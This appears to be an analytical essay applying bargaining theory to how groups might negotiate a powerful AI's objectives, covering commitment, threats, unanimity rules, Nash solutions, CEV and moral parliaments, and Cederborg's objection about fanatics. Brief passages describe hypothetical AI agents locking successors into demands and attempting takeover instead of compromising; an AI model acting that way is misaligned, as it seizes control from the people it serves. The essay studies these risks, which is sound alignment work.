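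If only one party loses nothing by waiting, the model predicts that a flexible opponent gives in immediately. The outcome depends on how much one party loses from delay relative to the other, even when both lose very little.

Forethought expects groups to keep differing in how patient they are, even in a technologically advanced society. Some may want resources soon, for instance to help people who are alive today, while others may not mind when they get them. Suppose a year's delay reduces an agreement's value by 1 percent for the first kind of group and by 0.01 percent for the second. As commitment becomes rare at the same rate on both sides, the second group's share approaches 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0001), or 99 percent. This holds even if the negotiation takes only an afternoon, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Concern for people alive today would then have almost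 no weight in the AI's objectives, for a reason unrelated to its merits.

A group might try to hide its impatience. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Abreu, Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti in which one party may be patient or impatient and the other cannot tell which. When commitment types are very rare and make fixed demands, the first party does as well as if it were known to be patient. An AI that read and published everyone's values would take this protection away from impatient groups.

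### A risk of breakdown in place of delay

Even if delay is free, the parties may fear that the negotiation will end without an agreement. The designers could build in such a risk, for example by giving each round a small chance of being the last. Let β be the probability of breakdown per unit of time, and let dᵢ be what party i gets after a breakdown. By waiting, party 2 risks losing the difference between party 1's offer and d₂, so party 1's concession rate becomes

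λ₁ = β(1 − a₁ − d₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Both concession rates are proportional to β, so even a tiny risk determines who wins the race. If the parties start with equal reputations, the one that asks for the smaller gain over its disagreement payoff wins. As commitment becomes rare, each party can therefore secure an equal gain, which is the Nash bargaining solution. This agrees with the result in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* for an uncertain deadline, where patience also stops mattering.

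Losing surplus to breakdown is worse than losing it to delay, even though the average loss is the same. In Example C, two evenly matched parties lose 0.2 of the surplus by waiting. If waiting did no harm except to risk a breakdown that left both with nothing, about one negotiation in five would end that way. Lowering the risk at each moment wouldn't help, because the parties would wait longer. A strike that wastes a fifth of the surplus is unfortunate, but a one-in-five chance of failing to agree on an AI's objectives could be a disaster if there is no second attempt.

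Fear of breakdown also favors groups that are more willing to risk it. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) studies a simple model in which each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown. Identical parties split the surplus equally, but a more risk-averse party gets less. Suppose the value party 1 gets rises in proportion to its share, while the value party 2 gets rises with the square root of its share, so that its first gains matter most. If disagreement gives both parties zero, the Nash solution gives party 1 two thirds and party 2 one third. So a group that would be nearly satisfied with a modest share may get less than one that always wants more.

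Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, finds that bargaining power shifts towards a party that can impose a deadline on a possibly obstinate opponent. A developer able to stop the simulation would have this power over the delegates and could use it to favor a group whose values it shared.

Delegates might also be able to ask the AI to rule on whether a demand is sincere. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, when a party could ask for a ruling and doesn't, its demand seems less likely to be sincere. In the earlier example, where only party 1 could ask and opportunities to ask arrived at a rate of 20 percent a week, party 1 got one fifth. Its failure to ask hurts it more when both parties are more patient. If they discounted at 0.1 percent a week instead of 5 percent, party 1 would get about half a percent.

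Negotiations can also last forever if both sides get opportunities often enough relative to how quickly they would otherwise build reputations. In a simulation where the parties lose almost nothing by waiting, they would build reputations extremely slowly, so even rare opportunities might be enough.

### What changes when the AI can read values

Abreu and Gul's commitment types follow a fixed rule, but people's values can lead to the same behavior. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Basak in which some parties prefer no deal to any share below a certain minimum. Others with a lower minimum imitate them, which leads to the same war of attrition. A group that truly regards a small share of the future as no better than failure is like the parties with the higher minimum.

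Suppose the AI can read such minimums without error. If it uses them only to build honest delegates and leaves each delegate uncertain about the others, a flexible delegate could still bluff, and the reputational model would still apply. But if the AI tells every delegate what the others will accept, bluffing fails, and a flexible delegate has no reason to hold out against one that is truly committed.

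Suppose 1 percent of groups will not accept less than 0.6 of the surplus, the rest are flexible, and all are equally patient. When types are hidden and every flexible group imitates the demand for 0.6, both kinds of group expect about 0.40. When types are visible, two flexible groups split the surplus evenly, and a committed group gets 0.6 from a flexible one. A flexible group then expects 0.499 and a committed group 0.594. Both do better because they no longer waste surplus on waiting. Transparency also removes the gain from pretending to be committed, but a group that really is committed now expects almost 0.1 more than a flexible one, whereas before it had no advantage.

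Groups that foresee this may make their values less flexible in advance. In the visible-commitment model, a fifth of them would commit to demanding a 0.6 share, and each group would expect to get 0.48. That is still more than the 0.40 they would expect without transparency, so transparency may be worth having even if groups respond to it this way.

The comparison is less favorable if groups can choose how much to insist on. When types are hidden, a greedy demand slows the growth of a party's reputation, as in Example B. Readable values remove this restraint, because a group that really will not take less than 0.9 gets 0.9 from any flexible group. Only the risk of meeting another uncompromising group discourages such a demand. If all committed groups insisted on 0.9, each group would expect only 0.18.

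An AI that reads values imperfectly would bring back some of the incentive to seem committed. Suppose it labels 95 percent of committed groups and 95 percent of flexible groups correctly, and 1 percent of groups are committed to demanding a 0.6 share. Because flexible groups are much more common, only 16 percent of the groups it labels committed would be. But a reputation of 0.16 is very strong against an opponent whose reputation is 0.01. A flexible group mislabeled as committed would expect about 0.59, compared with 0.40 for one labeled correctly. Groups would therefore try to deceive the AI instead of each other. Basak also found that more information about a party that is already stronger can reduce the total payoff.

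When the AI examines the groups' values also matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, counts changing one's own values as a form of commitment. It describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Human groups could make the same mistake over several years, since none could be sure how firm the others had become until the AI examined them all.

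The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that a conditional commitment, such as insisting on 60 percent unless the other side has made an incompatible demand, is enough to avoid this. If the other side knows that a high demand will make the commitment lapse, it has a reason to demand a lot, so each side may prefer to commit unconditionally.

### Whether the commitment survives idealization

A person who refuses to compromise in order to win more may no longer refuse once the AI works out what they would want after more knowledge and reflection. Yudkowsky would discard Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred would repudiate it if he hated Steve less, and a tactical refusal to compromise might disappear in the same way. But Yudkowsky would also let people's own wishes determine which of their desires the AI takes into account, and someone could sincerely want their refusal included. Forethought argues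 that if no moral facts exist independently of what people value, nothing determines how far reflection may move a person from their starting values. Two people could then idealize their values by different procedures, one that keeps the refusal and one that removes it.

### Who gains from new values

A union leader who makes a binding promise still wants higher wages, but someone who adopts new values may win more for those values and less for the old ones. Suppose Ann would get half the future by negotiating with a flexible group under her old values, but could get 0.8 by adopting new values that led her to refuse anything less. If a future shaped by the new values is worth only half as much by her old values as one shaped by the old, her 0.8 share is worth 0.4 by those old values, less than the 0.5 she would have had. She avoids a loss by her old values only if they rate the new future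 at least 62.5 percent as highly as the old one.

The threshold rises if the other group may have hardened too. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it also insists on 0.8. If Ann stays flexible, she expects 0.44. If she changes, she gets 0.8 only when the other group is flexible, so she expects 0.64. Changing is therefore worthwhile only if, judged by her old values, the new future is worth at least 69 percent as much as the old one.

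A group is therefore most tempted to keep what it wants and change only what it is willing to accept. It could keep all its aims but come to feel that a small share of the future would be a betrayal. In the same example, this raises its expected share from 0.44 to 0.64. But a deadlock would still be just as bad by the group's old values, even if the changed group no longer minded one.

People can also gain from changes in other people's values. A movement's founder might win more for the movement's aims by persuading followers to refuse compromise, even if this doesn't serve the values the followers held before. In the evolutionary models of toughness, nobody has to plan this, because tough bargainers earn more and so become more common over many rounds of bargaining. If people bargain over an AI's values only once, the rewards come too late to make uncompromising values more common beforehand.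 The prospect of a larger share can then spread those values only if people foresee the negotiation and act on it.

### Threats

A holdout denies others the benefits of an agreement, but a group can also threaten to make others worse off than if the group didn't exist. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Forethought's list of things that could block a good compromise includes carrying out threats but not refusing to settle.

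Forethought fears that threats could destroy much of the value of a compromise even if groups rarely carry them out. On many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones or take far fewer resources to produce, so a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. Even if nobody carries out a threat, scrupulous groups could lose most of their resources to extortion. Forethought is also unsure whether groups with different values would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. It says it has not studied the subject in depth. People have published little on threats because they are reluctant to spread research that might make threats more likely.

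Abreu and Pearce's reputational model converges to the Nash bargaining solution with threats, which suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose Alice and Bob can share a surplus of 1 and would otherwise get nothing. If Alice can carry out a threat that lowers her payoff by 0.01 and Bob's by 1, her share rises from 0.5 to 0.995. Values that are easy to hurt are therefore in a weak position in this kind of negotiation, however flexible or stubborn their holders are. The designers could prevent this by fixing the disagreement point so that no delegate can make it worse for another.

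The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a different remedy, which it calls a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One kind is a surrogate goal. Bob might come to care about some harmless event as much as he cares about the mistreatment of animals, so that Alice threatens to bring about that event instead. Bob keeps his old values, and the new goal serves them because no animal suffers if Alice carries out her threat.

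Another kind applies when the parties' demands are incompatible. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over what values to give a successor, and one demands 50 percent and the other 80. Under their original plans, one of them would set off a doomsday device. Under the improved plans, they make the same demands and don't need to agree on what would be fair, but both try to take over without using the device.

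The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the parties might demand more if they expected conflict to be less costly. In the visible-commitment model, if a deadlock between two groups committed to 0.75 leaves both with nothing, half of all groups commit and each group expects 0.375. If a deadlock instead leaves each with 0.1, 62.5 percent commit and each group expects only 0.344. Making conflict less harmful leaves all groups worse off in this case because more of them commit. A group therefore has reason to join such a scheme only if doing so won't lead others to raise their demands, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says that how to ensure this is an open question.

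### When many groups have to agree

So far, each party has needed the other's consent. With many parties, a holdout's power depends on whether the rest can go ahead without it. Fanning and Wolitzky list building a workable model of reputational bargaining among many parties as an open problem. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study a simpler case in which everyone can see who is committed. Before each round, every party announces the smallest share it will vote for. Each announcement has a fixed probability of binding for that round, and otherwise the party is free to accept less. A party drawn at random then proposes a division.

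Suppose there are three parties and a proposal needs two votes, so the proposer needs only one vote besides its own. It seeks that vote from whichever party demands the smaller share. If the other two parties both insisted on high shares, either could make sure of being included by asking for slightly less than the other. They undercut each other until neither insists on more than it could expect by waiting, and the first proposal passes. Miettinen and Vanberg prove the same result for any number of parties under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires every vote but one.

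Under unanimity, nobody can be left out, so asking for less no longer wins a place in the agreement. There is always an equilibrium in which each party insists on the most it could get if everyone else's commitment failed. They then agree only in a round when at most one commitment holds. An efficient equilibrium, in which each party insists on an equal share, exists only if commitments are reliable enough. Otherwise, someone would gain by asking for more and hoping another party's commitment fails.

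The table shows what happens if each commitment has a 50 percent chance of binding. The last column extends their three-party calculation to larger groups.

| Parties | Chance of agreement per round | Surplus left if a round's delay costs 5% | Surplus left if it costs one millionth | Reliability needed for an efficient equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 95% | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 18% | nearly 100% | 92% |
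| 20 | 0.002% | 0.04% | 95% | 96% |

With 20 parties, agreement takes about 50,000 rounds on average. That delay would destroy nearly all the value at stake in an ordinary negotiation, but very little in a fast simulation. This is some reason for optimism, but the result depends on each commitment lasting only one round. Uncompromising values that survive idealization don't lapse after a round, so running more rounds won't change them.

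In that case, even very rare holdouts could make unanimity impossible. Suppose 8 billion people each have a delegate with a veto, and one delegate in a million is truly uncompromising, which makes 8,000 holdouts. If each insists on 0.01 percent of the surplus, the rest can satisfy all of them and keep 20 percent. If each insists on 0.1 percent, their demands add up to eight times the surplus, and no agreement is possible. Forethought suggests giving a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, which would work for holdouts who insist on 0.01 percent but not for those who insist on 0.1 percent.

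A rule that requires all votes but one would not help either. It works in Miettinen and Vanberg's model because parties lower their demands to avoid being left out, which truly uncompromising delegates would not do. The rule would have to let the others proceed without any of the 8,000 uncompromising delegates. Requiring 99 percent of the votes would be enough, since it lets up to 80 million people be left out. No single holdout could then block an agreement, but any group larger than 1 percent of humanity still could, and its members might gain by becoming uncompromising together.

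Under majority rule, a reputation for stubbornness can be a disadvantage. Fanning and Wolitzky report Ma's finding that a party may benefit from seeming less stubborn than the others, because more winning coalitions will include it. A reputation for stubbornness can also hurt a party that negotiates with several others in public, as in the model by Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser.

But majority rule can leave out moderate groups as easily as stubborn ones. In Miettinen and Vanberg's three-party case, the proposer keeps more than two thirds, one party gets just under a third and the other gets nothing. The parties have equal chances beforehand, since the proposer is drawn at random and either of the others may be left out. But if most delegates find it easier to make deals with each other, a minority with unusual values could be excluded every time. Forethought also warns that a majority might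 ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly.

An AI could make this worse than it is in ordinary politics. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that a narrow majority today can't suddenly oppress a 49 percent minority without loss or risk to itself. If the majority barely cares about the issue, it won't vote for something that would start a civil war. A powerful AI that carried out the majority's wishes would remove that restraint. One remedy the post considers is to have the delegates negotiate without guaranteeing that the majority wins. That protects the minority by giving it some power to refuse, but the same power makes holding out worthwhile.

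Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to protect people without giving them bargaining power. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would act only to the extent that most people's idealized wishes agree, so a lone holdout couldn't stop it. But Yudkowsky would make it easier to prevent something than to bring it about, so a determined minority could block many things without being able to direct the AI. If the AI simply weighs objections, the minority gets nothing for withdrawing one. But if delegates can trade their objections for concessions, any power to block gives them bargaining power, and groups again have a reason to become uncompromising.

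## Uncompromising values when the settlement is computed by a rule

Delegates in a simulated negotiation make demands and wait for each other to give in. An AI could instead work out what each person values and choose the settlement with a formula, such as the Nash bargaining solution. Nobody would then need to build a reputation or keep up a bluff. But the formula depends on what people value and on what they would get without a settlement, so uncompromising values might still bring a larger share.

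### Valuing only a large share

Suppose two parties divide a future worth 1, and both get nothing if they don't settle. Party 2 has linear values, so a share is worth its size to that party. Party 1 values any share of at least 0.9 at 1 and any smaller share at 0.

If the AI has to pick a single division, the Nash solution gives party 1 exactly 0.9, because a smaller share would give party 1 no gain, making the product of the two gains zero, and a larger share would hurt party 2 without helping party 1.

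The AI can raise the product of the two parties' gains if it may use a lottery. Suppose party 1 gets 0.9 with probability p, and party 2 gets everything otherwise. Party 1's gain is p, and party 2's is 0.1p + (1 − p), which equals 1 − 0.9p. The product p(1 − 0.9p) is largest when p = 5/9, where it is about 0.28, compared with 0.1 for the single division. Party 1's expected share is 5/9 × 0.9, or 0.5.

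A person with linear values who adopted this threshold would gain nothing, because by their old values a 5/9 chance of 0.9 is worth the same as the half they would have had anyway. In the policy of accepting greedy demands only some of the time, 5/9 was also the limit on how often to accept a demand for 0.9. But a refusal there destroyed the surplus, whereas here the other 4/9 of the probability goes to party 2.

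The same calculation works for other thresholds. If party 1 values only shares of at least a, and a is more than one half, it gets a with probability 1/(2a).

| Smallest share party 1 values | Its share without lotteries | Its chance of that share with lotteries | Its expected share with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 83% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 56% | 0.5 |

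No other values would get party 1 more than half, in expectation, from a linear opponent, as long as party 1 considers getting nothing no worse than having no settlement. Suppose a settlement gave party 2 an expected share of only 0.4. The AI could add a 1 percent chance that party 2 gets everything. Party 1's gain would fall by 1 percent, while party 2's would rise by 1.5 percent, from 0.4 to 0.406, so the product of their gains would be larger. This works whenever party 2 gets less than half of the most it could gain. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, credits Joel Sobel with first seeing that this property protects parties against opponents who misrepresent their values.

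Lotteries also prevent deadlock. If both parties value only shares of at least 0.9, the AI tosses a coin to decide which of them gets what it wants. Without lotteries, every division leaves at least one party with no gain, so the product of their gains is always zero and the formula favors no division over another. This brings back the outcomes of the visible-commitment model, where an uncompromising party wins unless the other party is uncompromising too, which causes deadlock. Nash allowed lotteries, but people may not want to decide the future by one.

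### Preferring failure to a small share

The lottery protects party 2 only because party 1 is indifferent between a small share and no settlement. Suppose party 1 still wants as much of the future as possible, but now sees any share below 0.9 as a betrayal, worse than no settlement. It then values having no settlement as much as a share of 0.9. With 0.9 as party 1's disagreement payoff, Nash's formula gives it 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, or 0.95.

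A lottery doesn't help party 2 here, because a 5/9 chance of 0.9 is worth only 0.5 to party 1, which would rather have no settlement. Party 1 would have received half with its earlier values, so by those values it has nearly doubled its share. A milder change would also raise its share. If party 1 came to regard failure as no worse than a share of 0.2, it would get 0.6.

If both parties come to rate failure as highly as a share of 0.9, there is no settlement that both prefer to failure, with or without lotteries. They therefore get the disagreement outcome, which is worth nothing by their old values. Using a formula removes the reward for caring only about large shares, but not the reward for being content with failure.

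### Risk aversion and misreported values

Nash's formula also responds to much smaller differences in values. As in the earlier example, a party whose value rises with the square root of its share gets only one third against a party whose value is linear in its share. Starting from an even split, moving 0.01 of the future to the linear party raises that party's gain by 2 percent and lowers the other's by only 1 percent, so the product of the two gains rises. The AI keeps shifting the split toward the linear party until a further small shift would raise one gain and lower the other by the same percentage.

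The party with square-root values is risk-averse because it prefers getting half for certain to an even chance of getting everything. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, describes a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party does better if its opponent is more risk-averse. Later work extended this result to larger groups and to models with explicit offers.

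This gives cautious people a reason to hide their caution. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies parties who report their values before someone applies Nash's solution. If they are dividing a single good and can only claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, each does best to claim risk neutrality by reporting linear values, whatever the other reports. They then split the good equally, so the risk-averse party in the example gets half instead of a third.

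Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie would lie only by claiming to be cautious, so he lets the parties report any values that increase with their share. If the reports imply that a lottery would improve on some of the divisions, his rule tosses a coin and gives everything to the winner. Many outcomes are possible under this rule, including any efficient division that both parties, judging by their true values, find at least as good as the coin toss. In his example, which has the same linear and square-root values, the risk-averse party may end up with anything from a quarter to a half.

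A party that can commit to its report first can choose its favorite outcome in this range. If the linear party went first, it would claim that three quarters of the good is only half as valuable to it as all of it. The other party could then do no better than settle for a quarter, which it truly values as much as the coin toss.

Uncompromising values can win a party a larger share in the same way when the AI reads them correctly. Suppose party 2 has square-root values and party 1, previously linear, comes to value only shares of at least 0.75. Even if lotteries are allowed, party 1 now gets 0.75 for certain, compared with two thirds before. The formula guarantees party 2 half of its greatest possible gain, and a quarter of the future already provides that. A threshold of 0.9 would be too high, because party 1 would get its 0.9 with a probability of only 73 percent, for an expected share of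 about 0.66.

The cautious party would gain more by changing its own values. If it came to value only shares of at least one half, it would get one half from a linear opponent instead of one third. Measured by its old values, its payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.71. With a threshold of 0.9, it would get a lottery worth only 0.53 by its old values. The formula therefore gives a cautious party a reason to become harder to satisfy, but not to insist on nearly everything.

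The future consists of many goods, so people could also misreport which ones they want. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), Sobel showed that this need not be harmful when two parties divide several goods. Under a class of rules that includes Nash's, one possible result is the division the parties would reach if they traded on their true preferences in a market with equal budgets. Kıbrıs notes that no single report is always best in this setting. For public goods, which everyone shares, he needs additional assumptions to reach a comparable result. The public-goods case may be closer to setting an AI's objectives, since everyone has to live with the outcome.

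### Wanting others harmed

A party that insists on 0.9 takes a large share from others but doesn't want them to suffer. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) raises an objection about people who do want others to suffer. The objection concerns a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in which delegates, one for each person's idealized values, negotiate and vote on what the AI should do.

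The objection depends on what the delegates expect if they fail to agree. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, Bostrom (2009) has the delegates in his moral parliament act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this, so a majority cannot ignore everyone else. If a person gives 90 percent credence to egoism and 10 percent to total utilitarianism, the parliament might let the person live selfishly apart from some donations to research on existential risks.

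Newberry and Ord develop this rule, which they call proportional chances voting, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They distinguish it from picking a random dictator because the delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. But a delegate who finds no acceptable compromise votes for its own ideal outcome, so as far as the delegates know, one delegate's ideal will be chosen at random if they fail to agree.

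Newberry and Ord see an advantage in delegates bargaining even with small minorities to keep ballots "they would strongly want to avoid being drawn" out of the lottery. Cederborg's objection starts from this incentive. Suppose a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates would trade a small chance of that punishment for a high chance of a lesser one. If the heretics fear the worst punishment enough, their delegates will vote for the lesser one too. The lesser punishment can itself be horrific, as long as the AI can find a much worse one.

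In Abreu and Pearce's model, a party chooses a harmful action because of its effect on the settlement. The fanatics would punish heretics even if there were nothing to bargain over, so they are not making a threat, and an AI that could detect and disregard every bluff would still find them sincere.

Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament resists fanaticism because a theory gets no more votes by claiming that more is at stake. They are right about the votes, but Cederborg's fanatics get their influence from how much the heretics have at stake. The heretics would give up a great deal to avoid even a small chance of the worst punishment.

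Cederborg says his argument fails if the delegates don't expect a lottery. But without that expectation, any narrow majority could do whatever it wanted to everyone else.

### Ten people and twenty cakes

In a discussion with Cederborg, a reader proposed a small example for calculating how much the fanatics gain. It has nine heretics and one fanatic. One button can produce up to 20 cakes, and another tortures heretics. Each heretic's payoff is the number of new cakes they get, minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's payoff is the number of new cakes he gets, plus all the torture the heretics suffer, minus all the new cakes they get.

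Suppose first that nobody presses either button if the ten fail to agree. The reader suggested giving the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one. The fanatic gains 11 − 9, or 2, each heretic gains 1, and nobody is tortured. This is also the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the ten gains. If the fanatic had cared only about his own cake, like the others, everyone would have received two.

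Now suppose that if bargaining fails, one of the ten is drawn at random to decide the outcome, and that the fanatic, if drawn, would take all the cakes and inflict 100 units of torture on each heretic. Each heretic then expects 2 cakes and 10 units of torture, for a payoff of −8. The fanatic expects 0.1 × (20 + 900) − 0.9 × 20, or 74. The Nash solution gives the fanatic all 20 cakes and each heretic 6.2 units of torture. This raises each heretic's payoff to −6.2 and the fanatic's to 75.8, so all ten prefer it to the draw. If the fanatic could inflict 1,000 units on each heretic, the solution would give each heretic 96.2 units of torture.

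A stubborn person who wishes nobody harm does much worse. Suppose the tenth person cares only about getting at least 18 cakes. If failing to agree means no cakes, the Nash solution with lotteries gives him 18 cakes with probability 1/9, an average of two cakes. If failing to agree means the draw, that probability falls to about 10.1 percent.

| What the tenth person wants | Settlement if failure means no buttons | Settlement if failure means a random draw |
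|---|---|---|
| Only cake, like the others | 2 cakes each | 2 cakes each on average |
| Only 18 cakes or more | 2 cakes on average for him | 1.8 cakes on average for him |
| Cake for himself and harm to the others | 11 cakes for him, 1 for each of the others | 20 cakes for him, 6.2 units of torture for each of the others |

A random draw after failed talks therefore weakens holdouts but makes fanatics much stronger. Designers who chose it to discourage stubbornness would give the most power to people whose ideal outcome others fear most.

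The table also shows that becoming malicious can benefit a person, judged by their old values. Someone who cared only about cake would get 11 cakes instead of two, or all 20 under the draw, by sincerely coming to hate the others. But suppose two people came to hate the others in this way, and each regarded the other as a heretic and minded being tortured himself. If the other eight gained from a settlement, the two fanatics' payoffs would add up to less than zero, so at least one of them would prefer that nobody pressed a button. So if nobody pressed a button when bargaining failed, no settlement could benefit all ten.

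Under Bostrom's actual rule, the heretics are making concessions to avoid a danger that may not exist. If the talks failed and all nine voted for the same division of the cakes, that division would have the most votes and nobody would be tortured. They give in only because the designers have misled them about how the parliament counts votes.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by Diffractor, tentatively suggests basing the disagreement point on what each side would most want to do, given what the other does, instead of on what would most hurt the other. If parties choose their fallback actions to influence the settlement, someone with an option that costs them nothing, but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. The proposal may seem fairer, and it removes the reward for empty threats, but a sincere fanatic would still choose to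 harm the others. A commenter pointed out that this fallback gives people a further reason to change their preferences before bargaining, so that what they sincerely want to do if bargaining fails is closer to the most effective threat.

### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky accepted the objection. In a note added to Arbital's entry on extrapolated volition in 2023, he explains that the objection relies on what he calls negative skew, meaning that the same resources can do people far more harm than good. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven counts as 1 and nothing as 0, the draw is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to each of the others. They would rather have nothing, so the 1 percent can demand the whole future in exchange for doing no harm. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the draw would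 be worth 0.98, and the others would give up at most 0.02 to avoid it.

Yudkowsky concludes that a random draw should not be the starting point for such a negotiation. Earlier in the same entry, he had presented a related feature of the parliament as a strength. A small group that cared strongly about animals could use its limited influence to protect them without having to seize control of the AI. He had assumed that few people would want as strongly to cause harm.

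A reviewer of Cederborg's post thought its examples of extreme torture distracted readers from the main point, since five people sharing cake and spankings would have the same problem if one of them were a sadist. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence would have values as tidy as the output of a parliament. This second objection is a reason to doubt that anyone will build such a system, but it doesn't make the rule safer.

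A commenter on Cederborg's later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argued that developers are unlikely to give such objectives to the first very capable AIs. The commenter said that an instruction-following AI would be easier to build, and that developers would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that whoever controlled an instruction-following AI might still later build one that acts for everyone. He also doubted that the instruction-following AI would reliably warn them about a bad rule, because it would first need to know what makes a rule bad.

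The cake example came up in a debate about another proposal, by a researcher known as Davidad. He would let the delegates consider only outcomes that everyone prefers to having no superintelligence. That would rule out torturing heretics, and the reader argued that a settlement would still exist if there was enough cake to share.

Cederborg replied with the example of Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however large a share it gave him. If even one heretic refuses to be punished, no outcome can satisfy both him and Bob. Cederborg thinks that among billions of people, at least one will hold views like Bob's.

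The reader doubted that Bob's view would survive idealization, since Bob already lives among unpunished heretics and trades with them. Cederborg answered that Bob objects to who is in charge, not to their existence. Bob holds this view as a basic value, not as the result of a calculation, so learning more facts need not change it. The reader then agreed that if Bob kept this view, no outcome would pass Davidad's test.

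Next, the reader suggested comparing each outcome with one in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could no longer object that an unethical AI was in charge, because it would be in charge either way. Cederborg replied that another fanatic might not consider an inactive AI to be in charge, and so would prefer inaction to any settlement without punishment. The reader found this example less convincing than Bob, but accepted that if some people want others to be worse off, it is very likely that no outcome passes the test.

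Under Davidad's proposal, Bob gains nothing by refusing, because he blocks every settlement. Someone who shared his outlook but would accept a large enough concession could do much better. Cederborg expects that if designers relaxed the test until some outcomes passed, such people would dominate the result. They would gain because they would be nearly content with no settlement, like the party that sees a small share as a betrayal.
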